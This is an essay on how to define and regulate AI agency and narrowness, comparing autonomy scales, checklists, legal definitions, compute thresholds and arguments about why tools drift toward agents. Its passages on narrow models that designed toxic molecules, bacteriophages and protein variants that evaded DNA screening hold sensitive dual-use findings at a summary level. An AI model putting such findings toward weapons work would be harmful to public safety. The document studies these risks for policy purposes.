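| 1 | Does one automated task; a person directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; a person must be ready to take control | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
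| 3 | Does most tasks alone; a person gives input on critical decisions | A complex goal broken into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

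Efficacy depends on how much the system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present it as a grid, which amounts to a simple sum:

efficacy = impact (minor 1, intermediate 2, comprehensive 3) + environment (simulated 0, mediated 1, physical 2)

A system that only observes scores 0 everywhere. "Mediated" means the system affects the world only through people, as a tool AI does. An adviser whose users act on everything it recommends could score 3 + 1 = 4, the same as a robot with intermediate impact on its physical surroundings. This is an advantage over the report-or-execute criterion, which classifies every adviser as safe regardless of its influence.

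Other researchers have chosen different dimensions. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) use eight in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The choice of dimensions can determine how much agency a system is judged to have. For example, Chan and colleagues say that factory robots that work for long periods without an operator are autonomous but lack agency, because they stay within the factory and affect only the product. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, the same robots would get at least 3 for efficacy just for handling physical objects.

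### The six-item checklist

Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz (2025) offer a checklist instead of scales. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, adopt it for companies that want to classify their own systems. Its first half asks whether a system:

- pursues a goal,
- perceives its environment, and
- can act on that environment.

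A system that lacks any of these is non-agentic. One that has all of them has minimal agency, and it becomes an agentic system if it also:

- works in repeated cycles of perceiving and acting (iteration),
- changes its behaviour in response to feedback (adaptation), and
- has a defined stopping condition (termination).

Termination is an odd requirement for agency and makes more sense as a mark of good design. Under this requirement, a program that runs forever because nobody gave it a stopping condition would have only minimal agency, although it may need more supervision than one that stops.

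Liu and colleagues also drop the action requirement for types of system where they consider action inapplicable, such as assistants that only find and summarise information. These systems need only a goal and perception to count as minimally agentic. The dropped requirement is the one that separates agents from tools in Karnofsky's sense, so an assistant that is non-agentic on the original list becomes minimally agentic on theirs.

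### Five systems on the same scales

The table compares the schemes on five familiar systems. The chat assistant has no connection to other programs. The trading program places its own orders within fixed limits while staff watch, and the coding agent asks before running consequential commands. The scores for the chat assistant and the coding agent are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use, respectively. The other placements are estimates based on the definitions, and the last column uses the original checklist.

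| | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Observer (5) | 1 or 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Minimal agency |
| Route planner | Operator (1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Non-agentic |
| High-frequency trading program | Observer (5) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Agentic system, if it adapts |
| Chat assistant | Operator (1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Non-agentic |
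| Coding agent | Approver (4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Agentic system |

The thermostat is hard to place on the autonomy scale because the scale mixes the number of tasks with the amount of supervision. It automates one task, which fits level 1, but that is its only task and it needs no oversight, which fits level 5. It also scores higher than the chat assistant on efficacy, because heating a room is physical while advice goes through people. The trading program's environment doesn't fit any of the three categories. A stock market is not a tangible object, but the program trades without going through a person, so "physical" seems closest.

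One system clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The coding agent ranks above the chat assistant. The trading program and the chat assistant can't be ranked this way, because the trading program has more autonomy and efficacy, while the chat assistant has more complex goals and more generality. Such pairs are common. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published profiles of four systems, and three of the six possible pairs have no ranking. For example, they put a Waymo self-driving car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autonomy and efficacy, but below it in generality.

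A single score would rank the systems, but the ranking would depend on the weights chosen. If all four dimensions count equally, the trading program gets 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 11 and the chat assistant 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10. If generality counts double, the program gets 12 and the assistant 13. Adding the levels is also questionable because they only give an order, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The efficacy score already has this problem, because it treats one step of impact as equal to one step of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the efficacy score's weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

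Liu and colleagues try to avoid such trade-offs when they assess risk. They score a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much it is allowed to do and how sensitive its data is. A single 3 puts the system in the highest risk tier, so low scores on the other eleven dimensions can't offset a serious danger. In their illustrative scores, a decision-support system that only advises is in the top tier because it handles sensitive data, while an agent that makes purchases and payments is in the middle tier.

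The second result appears to be a mistake. Liu and colleagues gave the payment agent a score of 1 for its authority to act, which their own rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions should score 3, which would move the agent to the top tier as well. Taking the highest score avoids choosing weights, but it makes the result depend heavily on each score. This method also measures risk rather than agency. The adviser, for example, poses high risk but has little agency.

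### Where to put a threshold

Scales postpone the question of a line, but they do not remove it. A law that imposes duties on agents has to apply to some systems and not to others. Suppose a coding agent can propose 500 kinds of command, and its owner reads each one and decides whether to run it. Every week, the owner lets the agent run one more kind of command without asking. It seems to follow that:

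1. At the start, the system is a tool.
2. Allowing one more kind of command never turns a tool into an agent.
3. So after 500 weeks, when the system runs everything without asking, it is still a tool.

The conclusion is false, so the second premise must be false too. But then some particular week made the difference, and it is hard to believe that week 213 did when week 212 did not. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to choose it partly by convention.

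The choice is still not arbitrary, because the line has to leave the first week on one side and the last on the other. Permission to list files also matters far less than permission to delete a customer database, so a sensible rule would name the dangerous permissions instead of counting how many the agent has.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a language model becomes agentic when a developer puts it in an execution loop, such as the command-line loop in the website repair. They call this a difference in kind rather than a gradual change, and criticise the EU, the US standards body NIST and Singapore for treating autonomy as a matter of degree.

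Osmond and Jego are right that code either contains such a loop or does not, but this does not settle how much agency the system has, because the loop may control anything from a calculator to a bank account. They recognise this when they call a model in a loop with write access to a live database "highly agentic". They also describe autonomy as the absence of a person's confirmation between the model's text and its execution. The coding agent has the loop, but a person confirms its consequential commands, so for those commands it meets their first criterion and not their second. The obedient employee is the opposite case, since the software contains no loop but nobody checks the commands.

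Laws often set useful thresholds on gradual scales. A driver at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but a limit of 50 still makes a town safer, because drivers can see their speed and the police can measure it. A similar threshold for AI seems a good answer to the vagueness problem, provided that inspectors can observe it, developers cannot easily evade it, and crossing it is closely connected to the harm.

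Goal complexity is hard to observe, because two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a system "balances" subgoals. The user's role is easier to document, but a developer can evade this measure by adding an approval button that users press without reading. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at level 4. They also point out that an agent that can earn money alone carries similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval first.

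A better threshold would be access to specified actions, such as sending payments above a certain amount without independent confirmation. A bank can see which programs have that access and can enforce the limit itself. A developer might split a large payment into many small ones, so the limit should apply to the daily total. This rule would miss harm done through advice, so regulators would need a separate rule about influence on users. It also wouldn't settle how general a system has to be before it needs special rules.

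Without an agreed threshold, researchers each draw their own. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, includes those that show Chan and colleagues' characteristics "to some significant degree". It reports that 19.4% of the systems it lists disclose a formal safety policy, but a different reading of "significant" could change that figure. Wissuchek and Zschech give GitHub Copilot, which follows a programmer's work and suggests or changes code, as an example of an agentic system, while Feng and colleagues use a "copilot" to illustrate the lowest level of autonomy.

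*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) argues that the spectrum itself causes such confusion by making "agent" and "agentic" interchangeable, and that it will create difficulties for policy. The complaint is fair when people use "agentic" alone as vague praise, but it is much weaker against a published profile, which gives readers more information than either word.

### Official definitions

Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven official and private frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations as of March 2026. The EU's AI Act instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a model that gives advice and the same model run in a loop, so it does not separate tools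 from agents.

Osmond and Jego object that the Act relies on a system's intended purpose, although nobody can foresee the steps an agent will take. They also argue that a company changes what a system can do when it puts another firm's model in a loop and connects it to a live database, and that the Act does not make clear who is then liable. The first objection is weaker, because developers can foresee the kinds of step an agent's permissions allow, even if they cannot foresee each one. Osmond and Jego themselves insist that those permissions limit an agent's behaviour.

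They accuse two EU bodies of defining agentic AI by the number of agents. By their account, the European Data Protection Supervisor uses "agentic AI" only for an orchestrator that coordinates several agents, and the European Commission describes it in a report as "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask".

The number of agents is a poor threshold. One model in a loop can delete a database, while several models that only exchange messages may affect nothing outside their conversation. The threshold is also easy to evade, because a developer could replace five cooperating agents with one model that does five tasks in turn. Whether that counts as one agent or five depends on where an observer draws the boundary. Using this threshold also departs from older terminology. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) cites Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition, under which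 a single computing system can be an agent, and notes that multi-agent systems had become a separate subfield by the late 1990s.

But the criticism applies to two descriptive documents, not to binding EU law, because the AI Act's definition does not depend on the number of agents. The Data Protection Supervisor's description also mentions planning, external tools and memory, and it calls the simpler systems "AI agents" rather than overlooking them. This difference in terms would become a serious problem if a law attached duties only to "agentic AI". The EU is not alone in associating agentic AI with multiple agents. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, defines it as many agents under a central orchestrator, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists coordination with other agents among its attributes.

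Other official descriptions, as Osmond and Jego quote them, come closer to describing what such systems do. New Zealand's business ministry describes a system that performs tasks for a user by "designing its workflow and using available tools". An inspector can at least check the tools. Singapore's 2020 framework has a category for systems that execute decisions without human oversight, which would exclude a coding agent whose owner approves everything without reading it. The New South Wales government requires an agent to adapt "continuously through learning". Osmond and Jego reply that a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so most current agents meet this definition only if adjusting to earlier results in the text counts as learning.

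Osmond and Jego compiled a definition of agentic AI from the documentation of six AI developers. It covers systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools, other systems and other agents, "with minimal human intervention". It omits the loop that they consider decisive, and "minimal" is a matter of degree. It also describes the system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Taken literally, this phrase would mean that an agent that broke out of its guardrails no longer counted as agentic AI, which is a bad result for a definition meant to help regulators. A drafter could fix this by deleting the phrase and listing the actions that a system may not take without a person's consent.

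## How narrow a tool has to be

A list of forbidden actions does not restrict a system that only gives advice. The usual proposal is to keep such systems narrow, but "narrow" can refer to the task a developer offers the system for, the data it learned from, what it can do, or what its outputs can affect.

Suppose a supermarket puts a general language model on its website and instructs it to discuss only cooking. The model's task is narrow, but its abilities are as broad as before because the instruction doesn't change its weights. A customer who gets around the instruction can get help with software or chemistry. A chess program also has a single task, but it can produce only chess moves, whatever the input.

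Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who also works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) treats AI as narrow when, as with conventional software, people can foresee the kinds of thing it will do, even if they can't foresee the results. A top chess program, for example, may make moves nobody could predict, but it will generally do nothing except play chess. People can't reliably foresee even the kinds of thing a general model will do.

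A system built for a single task may still need broad abilities. Some people have called language models narrow because their training begins with one task, predicting the next word. Aguirre rejects this because predicting such varied text well requires many different abilities. Driving is also nominally one task, but a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough to be safe.

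A system that works in one domain can still affect many others. A coding model works only on software, but banks, hospitals and power stations run on software. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has a narrow ability, and its results matter throughout medicine.

| | Task on offer | Training data | Ability | Reach of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
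| Cooking assistant on a general model | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Narrow while the instruction holds |
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| Coding model | Narrow | Code, usually with much ordinary text | Broader than the name suggests | Very broad |

Of the four, only the chess program is narrow in every column, so it is a poor guide to the other three.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

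Aguirre does not ask that every tool be narrow. He argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. When he wrote, only humans combined all three. He thinks this combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them altogether.

A system that lacks one of the properties leaves something for people to do. If it is narrow, people must handle everything outside its domain, and if it is passive, they must carry out its advice. If it is weak, experts can still notice its mistakes. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that people would keep control, though each assumes that people actually do this work.

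Aguirre considers systems with only one of the properties the least problematic. His examples are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he would still permit many of them, including clever general oracles. His "Tool AI" is therefore a wider category than Karnofsky's, and even includes agents, as long as they are narrow and people can reliably control them.

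To put this into practice, Aguirre proposes regulating systems by how many of the three properties they have in strong form:

| Strong in | Examples | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A simple spam filter | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold, GPT-4, self-driving cars | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
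| All three | A general expert-level model working alone | Approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a switch-off that nobody can remove |

(A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use. The spam filter and the last example are illustrations. The others follow from Aguirre's own lists.)

Generality and autonomy are hard to inspect, so Aguirre backs up the tiers with limits on computation, which is easier to count. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, whatever its purpose. Companies would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second when running. Only a few firms make the specialised chips, and those chips could require a regularly renewed permit to work together in large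 numbers. He would also impose stricter liability on the developers of systems that have all three properties.

The caps limit computation, which he calls a proxy for capability, itself a proxy for risk. They don't measure narrowness, and he doesn't claim they do. By his figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap, and training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰. A protein model could therefore use a million times as much training computation as AlphaFold and stay under the cap. A weather model that exceeded the cap would be illegal even if it could only forecast the weather.

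The caps would also become less restrictive as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same held for the most capable systems, after five years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what had required nearly 10²⁹, since 2.5⁵ is about 98. He accepts that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and that it might not stay useful for very long.

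### Two awkward classifications

MuZero, another DeepMind program, can learn chess, Go and many video games without anyone supplying the rules. Aguirre lists it as strong in generality and intelligence, which puts it a tier above GPT-4. This looks like a mistake, because DeepMind trained MuZero separately on each game, and a copy that has learned Go can't play chess. The learning method is general, but each trained player is about as narrow as a system can be. A regulator should classify the trained player, and treat the method as evidence of how easily somebody could make another player.

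General advisers are a more serious difficulty. Under Aguirre's definition, a system is strong in autonomy if it can do long, complex tasks without much supervision, or if people can easily make it do so. A passive system, under his definition, must also stay very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". A chat model that anyone can put into a loop with a command line is therefore not passive once it works well that way. GPT-4 counts as passive mainly because it worked badly in such a loop. Aguirre writes that general models had stayed tool-like largely because they were not competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions.

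So a model can stop counting as passive by becoming more capable, even if what its developer offers stays the same. By these definitions, Karnofsky's planner belongs in the top tier even though it only displays plans, because it would probably be easy to turn into an agent.

Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous. He mentions deliberately training systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle would not have answered the town council that wanted to stop the floods. Unless these designs work, the only dependable ways to stay out of the danger zone under the three-way scheme are to keep a system weak or to keep it narrow, so narrowness matters much more than the scheme first suggests.

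### A world of tools by 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has tried to describe what such restraint would look like. In 2025 it published two scenarios, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviews with researchers and others, including Aguirre. One scenario, called Tool AI, explores whether narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI. According to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the scenarios run to 2035 and are meant as starting points for criticism rather than predictions.

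How narrow a tool has to be is loosely defined. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes tools that are "often narrow in scope" and extend human abilities without "too much general or agentic intelligence". The launch post instead describes powerful but controllable systems with limited agency. The description of the Future of Life Institute podcast *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) emphasises human oversight and democratic control.

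The conditions on scope and oversight are separate. A general assistant whose user examines every step meets the oversight condition but not the scope condition, while a trading program that runs unattended is narrow but has little oversight. The words "often", "limited" and "too much" are suitable for a scenario meant to prompt debate, but they are too vague to decide whether a particular model may be sold.

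It is also unclear how long the boundary would have to hold. One reader of the launch post quoted the scenario's statement that nearly every expert interviewed preferred this kind of future, "at least for the near term", and contrasted it with a survey on the same forum in which only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents. A member of the Foresight Institute team replied for the project that people had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society develop AGI later, when it was better prepared. The two results are compatible, since someone can want tools now without wanting a permanent ban on agents. But an interim boundary has to hold while the methods for crossing it get easier, so it needs a more exact definition than the scenario gives.

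### Narrow models that cause harm through people

Models that design molecules are narrow, but they can be dangerous. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a small company's drug-discovery program. The program generated candidate molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. The researchers turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and unknown molecules that it predicted to be more toxic.

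They made none of the molecules, and to turn one into a weapon, someone would have to synthesise it, check that the prediction was right and find a way to use it. Still, the program was narrow in its task, its data and its ability. Like Karnofsky's tool, it only scored candidates and reported the best. The danger came from a change to the scoring and from the importance of the subject.

More recent models can design working viruses. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used models from the Evo family, which learn from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. They generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, using a small, well-studied virus as a template. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced viruses that worked. The result shows that a model with no goals in the world and no skill outside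 genetics can design something that reproduces. Such viruses don't infect people, and some may become useful against resistant bacteria. Designing a dangerous human virus this way would be much harder, and the result does not show that anyone could do it.

Narrow models can also weaken protections. Companies that make custom DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available protein-design models to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. The screening programs missed many of the variants, and after an update they still missed about 3% of those that seemed most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it did not test whether the variants were toxic.

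Under Aguirre's count, such models are strong in intelligence at most, so they would sit in the same tier as AlphaFold, with no requirements before training. Aguirre says in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". The exception is right, and it means the tier has to depend on the subject as well as on the three properties. This is because a malicious expert can supply the autonomy and general skills that the model lacks, so the person and the model together have all three properties.

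A related danger is that general tools could help people who are not experts cause harm. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of Aguirre's chapter on tools, gives the example of someone who wants to make chemical weapons. With enough money, that person could already hire chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to commit an obvious crime. A capable and obedient tool removes both obstacles. Aguirre thinks improved versions of today's safeguards may be enough when companies control access to their systems. But users can probably remove the safeguards if companies publish the weights, so he wants strict limits on what anyone may release.

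One response is to narrow the training data. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would be poor at predicting them. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how well this lasts by giving the published model further training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model's predictions improved on related sequences it had not seen, though the recovered ability was modest. Leaving out the data was still worthwhile, since it makes misuse harder and stops casual users, but once the weights are published, anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it.

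### Joining narrow services

A developer might keep each part of a system narrow and then connect the parts. Eric Drexler proposed something like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises his proposal as the idea that superintelligence may come from narrow, task-specific systems rather than general agents.

Drexler called these systems services. Each performs a bounded task with limited time and resources and delivers a result. One translates documents, another designs circuits, and another tests the designs. Services can also develop new services, so the collection can extend its range indefinitely without any single machine having its own long-term plan for the world.

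Drexler's argument depends on separating the ability to learn from competence at a task, two things that people combine. A person who learns chemistry becomes a chemist with the same interests as before. In machine learning, a developer can run a general training process, take out a system that does one job, and stop it from learning further. Drexler also didn't think that a bounded task requires narrow knowledge. Good translation requires broad knowledge of the world, but a translation system's job is finished when it has produced the translation. He relied on limits to the task and to the system's resources, and accepted broad data.

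Aguirre cites Drexler in support of his own version, in which people combine AI components with ordinary software. The inner workings of some components may be impossible to understand, but no component comes close to AGI. Only the combined system is both general and highly capable. The components must communicate in a form that people can follow, even if a form that nobody can read could be more efficient.

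A system made of narrow tools is not necessarily narrow. Suppose a pharmaceutical firm has five narrow services: one reads papers, one proposes molecules, one predicts their effects, one plans how to make them and one orders materials. If a chemist examines each result and decides where to send it, the firm has a set of good tools. If a short program passes each result to the next service instead, the same services, unchanged, form a system that can turn a one-line request into a delivery of chemicals.

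Testing the services one at a time would miss dangers that arise only when they are combined. Twenty services require 20 individual tests, but there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to connect three different ones in sequence, and far more ways to build longer chains. Most of these chains are useless or harmless, but a dangerous one may contain no service that looks dangerous alone.

Aguirre wants autonomous systems to have guarantees that limit what they do, and he says each guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. Combining services makes that probability hard to calculate. If each of 20 services has a 1% chance per year of exceeding its limits, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the services share a flaw, the chance may be lower, but many of them can then fail at once, including those meant to check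 the others. The combined system can also do harm while every service stays within its limits, as the toxicity experiment showed by reversing a single score.

Shared flaws have become more likely since 2019. Drexler pictured many separately developed services, but developers now commonly give one general model different instructions for different roles, so the "planner", the "researcher" and the "reviewer" may be the same weights. Like the cooking assistant, such services are narrow only in the task they offer. This doesn't refute Drexler, whose limits on time, resources and memory can apply to a general model too. But only those limits then constrain the service, because the model is able to do other tasks. Aguirre expects that caps on computation would push developers back towards separate, simpler components, because a single huge model would no longer be an option.

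### Europe's threshold for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act already has a test for whether a model is general. It places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider puts them on the market. Under this definition, the model underlying the cooking assistant is general-purpose even if it is sold only for cooking, because what counts is the model's ability.

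"Significant" and "wide" left companies guessing, so in July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more exact criterion. A model normally counts as general-purpose if

- its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The criterion is only indicative. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that falls short still counts if it is general. Under the guidelines, a model trained on a broad range of internet text with computation above the threshold is general-purpose. A model built solely to transcribe speech is not, even if it exceeds the threshold and outputs text, because it can do nothing else. Models for playing chess or video games, or for simulating the weather, are also excluded.

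The figure of 10²³ is 10,000 times lower than Aguirre's training cap, which is not a disagreement, since the Commission wants to identify general models and Aguirre wants to prohibit the largest ones. (The Act has a further threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and adds further duties.)

A common rule of thumb shows how the number behaves near the line. The computation for training a language model is roughly

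6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces in the training text

Training a model with 3 billion weights on 3 trillion word-pieces of text takes about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training it on 6 trillion word-pieces takes 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. Both versions can chat about anything, though the second is somewhat better at it. The exception for models that are general despite falling below the threshold can cover the first version, but then somebody has to demonstrate that it is general, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

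Oddly, the condition on outputs also lets a model that only draws pictures from descriptions qualify if its training was large enough, because pictures serve many purposes. Aguirre, by contrast, gives image generators as examples of systems that are not strongly general. The Commission has in effect counted a wide range of uses as a wide range of tasks. That makes sense for a law about models that many other companies will build on, but it makes the test depend on how widely a model can be used as much as on what it can do.

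The test can exclude large biological models. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the same rule of thumb, that took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 20 times the threshold. But the model doesn't meet the criterion, because its outputs are DNA sequences and not language, images or video in the ordinary sense. This seems correct as a judgment about generality. A regulator would be wrong, though, to take "not general-purpose" to mean "low risk", and the criterion comes with no warning against doing so. It can exclude both a small chat model, because of its low training compute, and a model that designs viral genomes, because of the kind of output it produces.

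### Matching narrowness to the risk

For someone worried that a system will escape human control, narrow ability is what counts, because a system that can do only one kind of thing cannot handle the many different tasks involved in escaping. The best evidence of narrow ability is a physical or mathematical restriction on the system's output. A program that can output only legal chess moves is narrow however it works inside, at least as long as it has no other connection to the world. A model that outputs text has no such restriction, since text can express a plan, a program or a threat.

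For text models, then, evaluators have to test abilities well outside the task the model is offered for. They should first remove the developer's instructions, because a cooking assistant that declines to write software may only be following them. Then they should try hard to elicit the abilities with better prompts, a scaffold and some further training. A model that still fails is probably narrow, though that conclusion holds only for the methods they tried.

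The risk of misuse has to be assessed differently, because a narrow model can still give a skilled person exactly the help they were missing. Knowing that a model is narrow is not reassuring without knowing its subject. Assessing the risk requires comparing what people can do with the model to what similar people can do without it, on tasks as close to the dangerous ones as safety permits. Records of the training data help evaluators decide what to test, but they can replace the test only if outsiders cannot train the model further.

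Limiting the task a tool is offered for is the easiest way to make it narrow and the easiest to undo, but unlike stronger limits, it reduces ordinary mistakes. When the supermarket's assistant gives only recipes, staff know what its answers should look like and can spot a strange one. The supermarket can check whether the limit holds by reading the logs, which show what customers ask and how often they get something other than a recipe, and by deliberately trying to get around the instruction.

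Reach, meaning how far a model's mistakes could spread, is the one kind of narrowness that nobody can establish by examining the model. The same coding model may help with school exercises in one place and with the control software of a power grid in another. Someone has to trace where the code it writes ends up and who checks it along the way, and repeat this whenever a new customer connects the model to something important.

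## The incentives to give a tool more agency

Tracing where a model's outputs go and who checks them takes people's time, and a company that skips this work can move faster than its rivals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that such pressures will lead people to replace tools with agents. The economic reason Gwern gives is that waiting for a person is expensive. Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, so agents will beat tools even at answering questions.

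### What a person's approval costs

The economic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are useful only for that.
2. A process that has to wait for a person cannot finish before that person does.
3. As AI improves, its part of the work takes less time, so the person causes more and more of the delay. The person also catches fewer mistakes, because there are fewer to catch.
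4. In markets and wars, those who keep a person in the process lose to those who don't.
5. So people will choose agents unless agents are considerably worse.

The second and third premises rest on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part takes. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Speeding up everything else can at most double the speed of the whole process.

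The same proportions are easier to follow with slower decisions. Suppose that a program takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another 10 to approve it. The program then improves:

| Program's time | Total with the person | Total without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times as fast |
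| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times as fast |

With the overseer, the total time never falls below 10 minutes. As the program gets better, its owner gains more by removing the overseer, even though the overseer is no slower than before.

The limit is strict only for a single decision. A bank that approves a thousand loans a day can hire more staff to review them in parallel, so supervision costs it wages, and few customers will mind the ten-minute wait. Hiring doesn't help a trading firm, because the opportunity is gone by the time anyone has reviewed the trade. Gwern was therefore not surprised that Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 when its trading software went wrong. No firm in that business could stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions, so nobody could step in quickly. The case supports the argument that firms have an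 incentive to give software more agency, but it also shows that doing so can lead to large losses.

Gwern's evidence that people eventually add nothing is uneven. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mainly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. This is good evidence for chess, which has a clear goal and a quick result.

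The evidence from aviation is weaker because accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Gwern notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance. But if pilots prevented 99 crashes from autopilot failures for every crash they caused, human error would still account for every crash, and removing the pilots would lead to far more crashes.

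Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky expected AI to take the form of a tool because most software does, and Yudkowsky replied that most software doesn't. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix and applies stability control, and factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker. He argued that people notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. He thought programmers usually leave the person out because human advice takes too much effort to get or adds too little.

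This seems right as a correction to Karnofsky's picture of software. It is weaker evidence about general planners, because a stability control system can do only a few things, and engineers have tested all of them. Yudkowsky's account also implies that people will stay involved wherever the benefits of their advice outweigh its drawbacks. He mentions theorem-proving programs that follow a route suggested by a person. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing together, may slow or stop the move to agents.

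### Why acting might improve the answers

Gwern's other argument starts from the fact that some information is worth much more than the rest. Suppose engineers want to find, to the nearest metre, where the soil changes from clay to sand along 1,024 metres of river bank. They need about a thousand boreholes if they fix all the drilling sites in advance, but only ten if they choose each site after seeing the last result, because they can start in the middle and halve the remaining stretch each time (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

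According to Gwern, the same advantage appears at every level of an AI system:

- While it computes an answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep working.
- During training, it can choose the examples that will teach it most, or ask for new ones.
- Programs can choose the design of the network itself.
- In the outside world, a system can run experiments and learn from mistakes that no human record contains, because people avoid the worst ones.

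A tool that learns only from a fixed dataset can't make any of these choices. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which its developers first trained to predict human players' moves and then had play against itself. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength.

Most of these choices are harmless, however. Language models routinely concentrate on parts of their input, even when they only answer questions. Gwern calls all of these choices agency, arguing that there is no hard boundary between a program and its surroundings, only layers that it can control to varying degrees. Even if that is true, a developer can still decide which layers the program may control. Evidence that a network benefits from choosing its training examples does not show that it would benefit from sending emails.

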